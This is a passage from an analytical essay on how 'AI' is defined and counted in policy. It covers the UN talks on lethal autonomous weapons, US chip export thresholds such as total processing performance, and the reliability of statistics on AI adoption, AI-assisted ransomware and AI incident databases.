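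Both definitions exclude databases, including the one that listed the school in Minab as a military site, because a database does not engage targets. Australia told the group that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that give information to a LAWS. Sari's reading of "operating together" could still cover some of these systems, but only where an autonomous weapon uses their output.

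The battle-management network is the hardest case. Russia wanted a broader scope on this point, insisting that the definition cover weapons whose sensors, command systems and launchers are separate units, while Israel wanted only "integral" components. A network that sends each strike to an officer for approval seems to fall outside the definition. But if a setting can switch off the approval step, the network is still capable of attacking without a person, and the chair reads the definition as depending on capability. The word "can" in the December draft raises the same problem. Read literally, it could make any network with such a setting a LAWS from the day an army installs it, though the army would probably disagree.

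### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Review Conference met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Most states wanted to open treaty negotiations, but the conference ended early on Saturday, November 21 without doing so. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

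On Friday night the majority kept offering concessions. By about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both phrases had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028, and JURIST reports that states will decide only afterward whether the result is binding. JURIST also reports that the US favored voluntary norms and that Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

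Disagreement over definitions slowed the negotiations. In October 2025, Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* named the definition of LAWS and human control over them as key disagreements, and Liu thought the negotiating group might fail to reach consensus. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* cites distrust between states and a debate stuck on whether to have a treaty as reasons they had not fully agreed on a definition.

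But the group did agree on a definition in September, and the treaty mandate failed anyway. If the definition had been the main obstacle, that agreement should have made the November talks easier. The American delegate had already called the group "very close" on the definition on August 31. The wording that Russia reportedly rejected in the final hours concerned the legal force of the result, and none of it came from paragraph 25. A better definition would not have answered Russia's objection to new rules. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said in September that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions.

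The September report had already lost some content for similar reasons. The December draft included a rule that states "shall refrain" from making or transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully. In den Bosch deleted it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared "should" would weaken existing law, according to the United Nations transcript of September 3. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down". Austria blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations. Turkey accepted the report but said the group's work should not become a step toward a binding instrument, so the resistance went beyond Russia and the US.

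A year earlier, the British group Article 36, which campaigns for a treaty, had called a veto of negotiations by Russia, the US or others "bordering on likely" in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. States had not yet agreed on a definition when the group made that forecast, but they had by the time it proved right.

Political will therefore explains most of the result. This conclusion is uncertain, since states may have agreed on paragraph 25 partly because it had no consequences. Pakistan reminded the group that the definition "does not by itself prohibit anything", and Norway was content to leave some "constructive ambiguity" for later. In a binding treaty, whether a missile-defense battery is a LAWS would affect what a government could buy. Czechia and China would have much more reason to fight over the wording, and a government that wanted no treaty could use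 the same fight to delay one. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a government was objecting to the wording itself or trying to delay the treaty.

### Agreements that do name AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention is legally binding on states that ratify it, but Article 3 excludes national defense matters and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. The convention defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD and the EU, so the definition depends on what a system "infers".

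The US and Israel both signed the convention. Its exclusion depends on who uses the software and what for, so it would apply to Lavender and the Maven Smart System whether their owners called them AI, a database or statistics. Armies can therefore call their own systems AI without any risk under this treaty.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers far more military software. It describes AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, and it mentions weapons, decision-support systems, and payroll and accounting software. The declaration is not binding, but the states that endorse it say they should test such systems, train their users and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses.

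The declaration would apply to Maven, which no version of the LAWS definition clearly covers. But the AI label might still direct attention to the wrong software. An army could test Maven's image recognition thoroughly, as the declaration recommends, and still leave an outdated record like the one for Minab in its target database.

US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, doesn't mention AI in its definition of an autonomous weapon. It defines one as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive explicitly excludes mines, which avoids the argument about whether a mine's trigger identifies anyone. It covers guns like the Phalanx, but exempts them from the senior officials' approval it requires for other autonomous weapons, as long as operators supervise them and they defend crewed ships or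 bases against objects such as missiles.

The Pentagon added requirements about AI when it reissued the directive in 2023. In a commentary on the new text for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre connects these requirements to deep learning systems, which are often hard to explain. Whether the directive covers a weapon therefore depends on what the weapon does, while some of the requirements depend on the technique it uses. A gun that follows fixed rules has to meet the general testing requirements, and a weapon that uses a neural network has to meet additional ones. This is roughly the division suggested earlier for the EU's high-risk rules. A treaty could do the same and name a short list of exceptions, although each exception would need a definition.

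### The person with the button

Defining weapons by function makes it harder to escape a rule by renaming the software. An army that called a self-targeting drone's neural network "ordinary signal processing" would gain nothing under paragraph 25. But the definition also covers weapons from the 1980s, so diplomats have to spend time deciding whether to exempt them.

The definition's other, larger gap is that it excludes software that only recommends targets if a person makes the decision. Even the 20-second approvals that an Israeli officer described for Lavender's targets would make a strike human-directed on a plain reading of "without intervention". Renaming the software doesn't help an army avoid the definition, but adding a human approval step might. Cuba made the related argument in Geneva that choosing a target at the planning stage doesn't guarantee meaningful control over the attack.

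*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn et al., 2025) warns that decision-support systems may not count as autonomous weapons yet still lead to many more civilian deaths. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two types by how they affect the decision to use force. This seems more useful than asking whether a person formally approved the strike. SIPRI (2025) argues that states may be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI.

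Widening the definition of LAWS to include every program that helps choose a target would be a mistake, because it would cover maps and spreadsheets, as the SEC's 2023 proposal on trading software did, and give reluctant governments another reason to refuse a treaty. A separate rule could apply to any system that recommends people or objects for attack, whatever its technique, and require armies to record the age of the underlying intelligence and how long a reviewer spent on each target. Those records would have been useful at Minab and in Gaza. The expert group's mandate for 2027 and 2028 concerns autonomous weapons, so its members would probably have to agree on such a rule elsewhere.

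## Export control lists and what they name

Exporters have to know whether a product needs a license before they ship it, so the officials who write export control lists can leave less ambiguity than the Geneva delegates could. They have tried several ways of naming AI. Many governments copy much of their lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on which civilian goods with military uses its members should license. Its list has had an entry for "neural computers" since the 1990s.

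### A computer that imitates neurons

Entry 4.A.4 covers three unusual kinds of computer. Its technical note defines a neural computer as a device that mimics neurons and whose hardware can change the strength and number of connections between its parts based on past data.

Read literally, that definition excludes nearly all the hardware that runs neural networks today. Most neural networks run on graphics chips (GPUs), which store connection strengths as numbers in memory. Training changes those numbers but not the hardware. Loihi, an Intel research chip with circuits that adjust their own connections, fits the definition much better, but few people outside laboratories have used one.

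The same entry covers "systolic array computers". Google describes the core of its AI chips as a systolic array, but the entry covers only computers whose users can control the flow of data at the level of single logic gates, which Google's customers can't do. The American version of the entry was still in force in 2026, according to the reference page *Classification Details*. The entry has played no visible part in the disputes over AI chips.

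### A list of whole fields

In 2018 Congress told the US Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. That November, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comments on 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight, in its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018).

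The AI category had 11 examples. Some were fairly specific, such as voice cloning, but others were entire fields, such as computer vision, planning ("scheduling, game playing") and expert systems. BIS gave decision-support systems as an example of expert systems. A separate category for data analytics included "automated analysis algorithms", which could describe Australia's income averaging.

The law firm Orrick's *Initiative to Designate Emerging and Foundational Technologies* (2018) told clients that companies might need licenses to export a listed technology to China and elsewhere, and might have to notify the government of foreign investments in them. Universities and technology companies objected that much AI research is public, that foreign laboratories already use the same methods, and that controls on a whole field would push the work abroad.

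The notice was as broad as its critics said, but BIS had not proposed to control everything in it. BIS described the categories as places to look for specific technologies and excluded fundamental research. *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (BIS, 2019) added the first items, which the Wassenaar countries had already agreed on. They included post-quantum cryptography and underwater microphones but no AI.

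### One kind of neural network

The first American control aimed squarely at AI software came in January 2020 and was extremely narrow. It covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network common in image recognition, to analyze satellite images and similar data. The software also had to meet four conditions:

- It gives users a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle.
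- It adjusts the examples for scale, color and rotation.
- It trains the network on them.
- It uses the trained network to find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

Exporters needed a license for every country except Canada. BIS adopted the control for one year and then renewed it in 2021 and 2022.

The entry clearly excluded spreadsheets, but a developer could avoid the control by removing the graphical interface. The entry also covered only software that trained convolutional networks. In October 2020, nine months after the rule, Google researchers showed that a different design, the vision transformer, could match or beat the best convolutional networks at recognizing images. Software that trained a transformer to find the same tanks would have fallen outside the entry.

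### Counting operations

In October 2022 BIS moved its main effort from software to chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the change by citing China's efforts to modernize its military and the use of advanced chips and supercomputers to process and analyze data. AI was prominent in the stated reasons, but the new chip entry, 3A090, used numerical criteria.

The main number is now total processing performance (TPP):

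TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can theoretically perform each second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the work in running a neural network. The formula includes a factor of 2 because it counts each one as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits, and the exporter uses whichever size gives the highest result.

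Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, can do 156 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can do about 165 trillion, for a TPP of about 5,285. It went on sale five days after BIS issued its first chip rule.

That rule did not cover the card because the 2022 entry applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The entry included this condition because training a large model requires many chips to work together. Nvidia soon sold China the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800, a similar version of its more powerful H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which rivaled leading American models at the end of 2024.

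BIS closed this gap in October 2023. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with simpler ones that ignore the links between chips. One was performance density, TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with two smaller ones, each with a TPP just under 4,800. Under the 2023 rule, a data-center chip with a TPP of 1,600 needs a license if its density is at least 5.92. Only silicon made with fairly modern processes counts toward the area, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding a cheap block of old circuitry.

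### What the box says

The 2023 entry exempts chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centers if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. Nvidia used the exception in December 2023 with the RTX 4090 D, a card for the Chinese market. It has the same silicon as the RTX 4090, but Nvidia disabled about a ninth of its processing cores, which brought the TPP down to about 4,707.

| Chip | Sold for | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Export to China under the 2023 criteria |
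|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Data centers | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | License needed |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | License, or advance notice to BIS under an exception |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | No license needed |
| The same card, if sold for data centers | Data centers | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | License needed |
| H20 | Data centers | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No license needed |

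The third and fourth rows describe the same chip. Its density is well above 5.92, so it would need a license if Nvidia advertised it for data centers. The chip's legal status therefore depends partly on how the seller describes it, much as a vendor's sales materials can help make software high-risk under the EU AI Act. Nvidia had reason to describe it as a gaming card, because it is good for games and the license for Nvidia's gaming software has prohibited most data-center use since 2017. But buyers may use it differently. Hardware news sites reported in late 2023 that Chinese workshops were rebuilding RTX 4090s to fit into servers.

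BIS has since given less weight to how a chip is described. Under a January 2025 rule, chip factories must presume that an advanced chip from a designer BIS has not approved exceeds the threshold and is intended for data centers. The designer can rebut this presumption in certain ways, for example with evidence that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A transistor test is harder to satisfy by changing how the chip is marketed.

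The criteria can also cover products that nobody thinks of as AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has checked more than 900 chips against the tests for total performance, density and marketing. It points out that an ordinary central processor would need a license if it crossed the thresholds, regardless of what BIS intended. A processor that fast could also run large neural networks, so the criteria may be less overbroad than they seem.

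### Model weights

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control AI models directly. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 expanded BIS's chip controls and created entry 4E091, which covers the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ operations in training, the same figure California's SB 53 uses.

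An A100 performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about a year at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations. Unlike a chip's total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations used to train a model can't be calculated from a data sheet, so the government would have had to rely on the developer's records.

It never did so. GAO, Congress's auditor, gives May 15, 2025 as the general compliance date. Two days earlier, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so before then anyone who read only the published regulations would have concluded that the US controlled exports of its best closed models.

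The announcement also confused people about older rules. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to the foreign offices of companies headquartered in China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes guidance BIS issued on May 31, 2026 explaining that this requirement was still in force.

### The rules in late 2026

The chip entry and its performance measures remain the basis of the American controls, but crossing a threshold only means that an exporter must apply for a license. Nvidia's H200, for example, has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licenses to export the H200 and similar chips to China. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. One condition is that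 shipments of a product to China and Macau may total no more than half of what the seller ships to American users.

In November BIS addressed companies that rent chips instead of buying them. It had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train a model on chips in another country, even if no one could legally have shipped those chips to China.

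BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a license when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them.

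The rule also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Subsidiaries of American companies can avoid these requirements by reporting their shipments. BIS also narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption about data-center chips and removed the entry on model weights.

The new data-center requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. These are often very large machine-learning systems and can run on the same chips as a chatbot, but BIS exempted them because it considers what they do less of a threat to national security. The exemption depends entirely on function, so a data center that relies on it will need some way to know that its customer has not begun to train a language model.

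A September order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), switched the federal government to the term "super intelligence". BIS followed the order in its press release, describing the products as "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement on the same rule, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP called them "AI chips".

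Renaming AI "superintelligence" (SI) did not change which chips are controlled. The A100, for example, has a total processing performance of 4,992, which is still above the threshold of 4,800. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI. The wording could still mislead threat assessments. BIS warns that Chinese companies could use American chips "to train advanced SI models". A foreign analyst who didn't know about the order might take this as an official view that China was close to building machines far more capable than people.

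### China's recommendation algorithm

China restricts exports of a function that the November rule exempts. In August 2020 President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later China added "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis" to its list of technologies that companies may export only with a license. The phrase describes the system that picks each TikTok user's next video.

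The entry covering TikTok's recommender calls it "data analysis" and doesn't mention AI, although another entry in the same revision covers "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology", such as speech recognition. The "data analysis" label made the control broader, even though it looks like underlabeling. ByteDance could not have escaped the control by arguing that its system was too simple to count as AI, because the entry covers any personalized recommendation that relies on data.

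The control gave the Chinese government a say in any sale that included the algorithm. In 2023 its commerce ministry said that selling TikTok would involve exporting technology and would need approval. The 2024 American law also described the software by its function. To avoid a ban, TikTok could not cooperate with ByteDance on operating "a content recommendation algorithm". Both governments could regulate the same software without deciding whether it was AI.

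ByteDance settled the matter in January 2026 with a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%. The new company licensed the algorithm and agreed to retrain it on American users' data. The listing probably helped China avoid an outright sale of the algorithm, though the Chinese government has other ways to stop a company from selling its technology.

Congress treated a foreign company's recommender as a security threat, and BIS later treated recommenders as fairly harmless. These positions are compatible because Congress was worried about who chooses what Americans watch and who holds their data, while BIS was worried about weapons and cyberattacks. A single list of dangerous "AI technologies" could not have reflected both positions, because recommenders would have been either on it or off it.

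### Clear numbers that age

Nvidia's response to measurable thresholds is the best argument for them. To stay below the limits, it slowed the A100's links and disabled cores in the RTX 4090. Renaming the chips would not have helped, except with the data-center test. An exporter can also check a chip's total processing performance (TPP) in a minute. By contrast, a company that wanted to escape a control on "expert systems" could have described its product as a search tool, and BIS would have had to argue about what the words meant.

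The drawback is that chip designers can also read the threshold and design chips that fall below it. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular cutoff so that China could use it for AI, she would control the new chip the next day. But the A800 and H800 had been on sale for most of a year before BIS changed the criteria.

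Thresholds also reflect what officials considered important when they wrote them. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 thresholds. Data-center chips need at least advance notice to BIS if they have a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20, at 2,368 and 2.9, meets neither pair of criteria. Its TPP is 15% of the H100's, but it can read its memory faster, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35.

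Memory speed matters because a chip has to read nearly all of a language model's weights to produce each word or piece of a word. Suppose the weights take up 70 gigabytes. For one user at a time, memory speed limits the permitted H20, which reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, to about 4,000 / 70 = 57 pieces a second, and the forbidden H100 to about 48. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that the controls date from a time when running models mattered less to progress. Developers now run models on a huge scale to generate training data and let them reason longer before answering.

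In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20, and any chip with similar memory or link speeds, now needed a license for China. A few months later it allowed sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. Officials can correct an outdated threshold quickly, but each exception makes the published number a less reliable guide to what a company may sell.

An outdated threshold still seems less of a problem than a vague category. When a number is wrong, people can show by how much, and BIS can change it. The 2018 list of fields gave exporters nothing to calculate. Rules based on function work better when the danger lies in a particular use, as with TikTok, but a government can rarely see what a foreign customer does with a chip after it arrives.

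A threshold can specify exactly what needs an export license without keeping chips out of China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a brief summary that doesn't explain the method. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its server and cooling, that would be about a million H100s. The estimate may be too high, but even a fraction of that many chips would be enough to train very large models.

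Whether the controls have slowed China's military is even harder to establish. Nobody can observe how many chips its army would have had without them, and the progress of a civilian company such as DeepSeek is uncertain evidence of what the army can do. Many military uses of AI also need little computing power. In 2025 Ukrainian officials reported finding an Nvidia Jetson, a small module that companies also put in delivery robots, inside a Russian attack drone. A chip that can help a drone recognize a truck falls far below the 4,800 threshold.

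## Counts of AI used to judge threats and forecast capability

To measure the share of companies that use AI, or of cyberattacks that involve it, somebody has to look at each case, or ask a person who knows it, and decide whether to call the software AI. Officials then cite the figures in threat assessments, and forecasters fit trend lines to them. An exporter, by contrast, can calculate a chip's total processing performance from its data sheet.

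### How labels change a count

Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of cyberattacks involve AI. Investigators will miss some of the true cases and wrongly label some of the others, so the analyst ends up with

reported share = true share × share of true cases labeled + (1 − true share) × share of other cases labeled

If 5% of attacks involve AI, and investigators label 90% of those and 5% of the rest as AI, the reported share is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%. If AI then becomes a fashionable explanation and investigators wrongly label 15% of the rest, the reported share rises to 18.75%, although attackers' use of AI hasn't changed. Only 24% of the attacks labeled AI now involve it, down from 49%.

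| Situation | True share | True cases labeled | Other cases labeled | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 90% | 5% | 9.25% |
| More false labels | 5% | 90% | 15% | 18.75% |
| Real growth | 16.2% | 90% | 5% | 18.75% |
| AI is common | 60% | 90% | 5% | 56% |
| AI is common and people hide it | 60% | 70% | 5% | 44% |

An analyst who sees only the reported share can't tell more false labels from real growth. With the two labeling rates, the analyst could work backward:

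true share = (reported share − share of other cases labeled) / (share of true cases labeled − share of other cases labeled)

Epidemiologists use this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They can measure the test's error rates on patients whose condition they already know, but hardly anyone has done the equivalent for AI labels.

If labeling error rates stay constant, the reported share of AI cases is wrong but still moves in the right direction. Trends become misleading when those rates change. False labels cause most of the error while AI is rare, because there are many more non-AI cases to mislabel, but missed AI cases matter more once AI is common.

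### The Census question

The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of American businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to cover AI use "in any business function", according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The share of firms that reported using AI had climbed gradually to about 10%, then jumped to 17% with the new question. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old question had missed, not to a surge in adoption. If 17% was close to the truth and few firms said yes by mistake, the old question had caught only about 59% of the firms that used AI. A bakery whose owner used a chatbot to write advertisements, for example, could honestly have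 said that it did not use AI to produce goods.

The wording change affects forecasts. The share was 3.7% when the Bureau first asked, in September 2023, and under the old wording it doubled about every 18 months. A forecaster who joined the old and new series would find a doubling time of about 12 months and, starting from 17% in December 2025, would predict about 33% a year later. The 18-month rate would give about 27%, which is much closer to the figure Fortune reported in December 2026, when about a quarter of US businesses used AI. The close match is partly luck, since adoption can't keep doubling for long.

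The narrow question did give consistent results. In early 2025, about 9% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and actual use at mid-year matched that forecast (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* handles the change of question properly by charting only the answers to the current one.

A single survey question can also produce different figures depending on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% if each firm is weighted by its number of employees. The second figure is higher because large firms use AI more. By May, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees did. The first figure is more useful for selling software to small businesses, and the second for estimating how many workers AI could affect, though not everyone at a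 firm that uses AI uses it themselves.

### Ransomware counted by the gang

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

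The 2,272 attacks counted as "AI" attacks, out of 2,811 in total, were all the attacks by eight gangs judged to use AI, including 815 by LockBit and 548 by RansomHub. The attacks were not individually assessed for AI use, so the count may include some that did not involve it.

The total is also a problem because it exactly matches the number of attacks that the paper lists for ten gangs in 2024, under a heading that describes all ten as associated with AI. The list includes the eight gangs, and the other two, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539 attacks. The 80.83% therefore seems to be the eight gangs' share of attacks by ten selected gangs, with all other ransomware gangs left out.

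The evidence about the gangs was thin too. For four of the eight, which carried out three quarters of the "AI" attacks, Siegel and colleagues cited only US government advisories on the gangs. For Akira, they cited a web page headed "Poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025, experts warn", but a prediction about 2025 is weak evidence that 314 attacks in 2024 used AI. The evidence was strongest for Funksec, whose use of AI the security company Check Point had analyzed. Funksec's 74 attacks make up 2.6% of the total, and counting all of them assumes that it used AI in every one.

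Much of the paper also labels ordinary malware as AI. It calls WannaCry and NotPetya AI-powered attacks, although both spread in 2017 by following fixed instructions, without any learning. It describes LockBit 3.0 as using AI models to choose the best time to encrypt files, such as nights, weekends and holidays, but a program can do this with only a clock and a calendar.

Trade reporters made the claim stronger. The figure counted attacks by gangs that supposedly used AI, but *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) described the attacks themselves as "powered by artificial intelligence" and added that the figure "isn't theoretical".

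Security researchers then examined the paper's method. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and denied that almost every major group used AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT Sloan removed the paper and said it was being updated. Siegel replied that its main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare. Those points are sensible, but none depends on the 80% figure.

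The withdrawal leaves the true share unknown. Beaumont's objection is good evidence that the share was far below 80% in 2024, but not that it was zero, since a gang can use a chatbot to polish its emails without leaving any trace outsiders would see.

### PromptLock and the attacks that followed

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET found a program it named PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. According to ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025), PromptLock carried fixed prompts and sent them to an OpenAI language model that people can run on their own hardware. The model replied with short scripts, which PromptLock ran to search the victim's files, copy some of them and encrypt them.

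Researchers at New York University then told ESET that the ransomware closely resembled a prototype they had built to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack, as NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains. No criminal is known to have used it.

PromptLock differs from the MIT paper because its AI label was accurate, as a language model did write the scripts. The error was treating a demonstration as an attack. ESET (2025) had called the program a proof of concept in its first press release, though a reader could easily have remembered only "the first AI-powered ransomware". Anyone counting AI attacks in September 2025 should have left it out.

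Soon after the demonstration, Google's analysts found malware in actual use that called on language models while it ran, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. They published the finding in November 2025, the same month the withdrawal of the MIT paper made the news.

A year later the evidence was much stronger. At the start of November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI could bring an unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organizations in several sectors had reported attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models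 plan and run hacking tools (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Security testers built these frameworks to probe their clients' defenses.

The NCSC's claim is better supported than the MIT figure because it concerns particular tools in particular incidents. The agency named Artex as the main tool, along with five others. It said AI made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploited no new kinds of weakness. It gave no percentage, so the size of the rise is unknown.

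A later count could easily be too low instead. The NCSC said that today's frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, so investigators probably label a high share of AI attacks correctly. If criminals adopt quieter tools, that share will fall, and the reported number of AI attacks could decline while the real number keeps growing.

### What gets into an incident database

Policymakers who want to know how often AI causes harm can turn to public databases of incidents. The volunteer-edited AI Incident Database has no fixed boundary for what counts as AI. According to the database, there are no clear lines between algorithms and intelligence, so it accepts or rejects reports under a growing set of rules.

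The AI Incident Database's current rules guard against both kinds of wrong label. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors not to accept an event merely because an organization calls its program "AI", but to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. For example, a leak of employee data from a company's AI project doesn't qualify if it resulted from a failure of ordinary access controls. Demonstrations that hurt nobody don't qualify either, so PromptLock would normally count as an "issue", not an incident.

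The definition of an AI system is broad, however, and can include rules, databases and human operators. The database has long listed Australia's Robodebt, which mostly worked by dividing people's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. It also lists the Minab school strike, and a machine classifier has recorded AI as the cause, although Maven's role is still disputed. Both entries may be useful for research on automated harm, but they would distort a count of harms from machine learning.

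The OECD runs a separate monitor that relies on software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events and tags them with concepts such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition". The monitor takes only events with AI tags, about 1,000 a day. Language models then classify each event as an incident if harm occurred, a hazard if harm plausibly could occur, or unrelated.

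This method relies on journalists' labels from the start. If reporters call a trained model "a database", the event may never get a tag, and no later step can recover it. Overlabeling is more likely to be caught, but the language model judges from the article, so if a reporter wrongly calls a program AI, it will usually repeat the error. The monitor could not have detected that Cox's "Active Listening" contained no AI until the FTC said so.

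The models can also give conflicting answers about whether an incident occurred. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) correctly lists PromptLock, a university experiment, as a hazard. But the monitor classified two of the five articles listed there as actual incidents, one of them on the ground that the software "directly leads to harm by encrypting or locking users' data". The monitor uses the classification given to the majority of articles, so two more articles like those would have led it to record the experiment as an incident.

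Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat their database as a census or its counts as accident rates. Rich countries, famous companies and English-language news are likely to be overrepresented. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sensibly studies each theme's share of coverage instead of raw totals. If journalists simply write more about AI each year, that inflates every theme's total but leaves its share roughly the same.

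### What governments say they use and spend

Since an executive order of December 2020, most US federal agencies have had to publish lists of their AI uses. GAO reported in December 2023 that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. It found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the lists, and two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. Stanford researchers had earlier pointed out that US Customs and Border Protection left out a face-matching system for travelers that it had described publicly.

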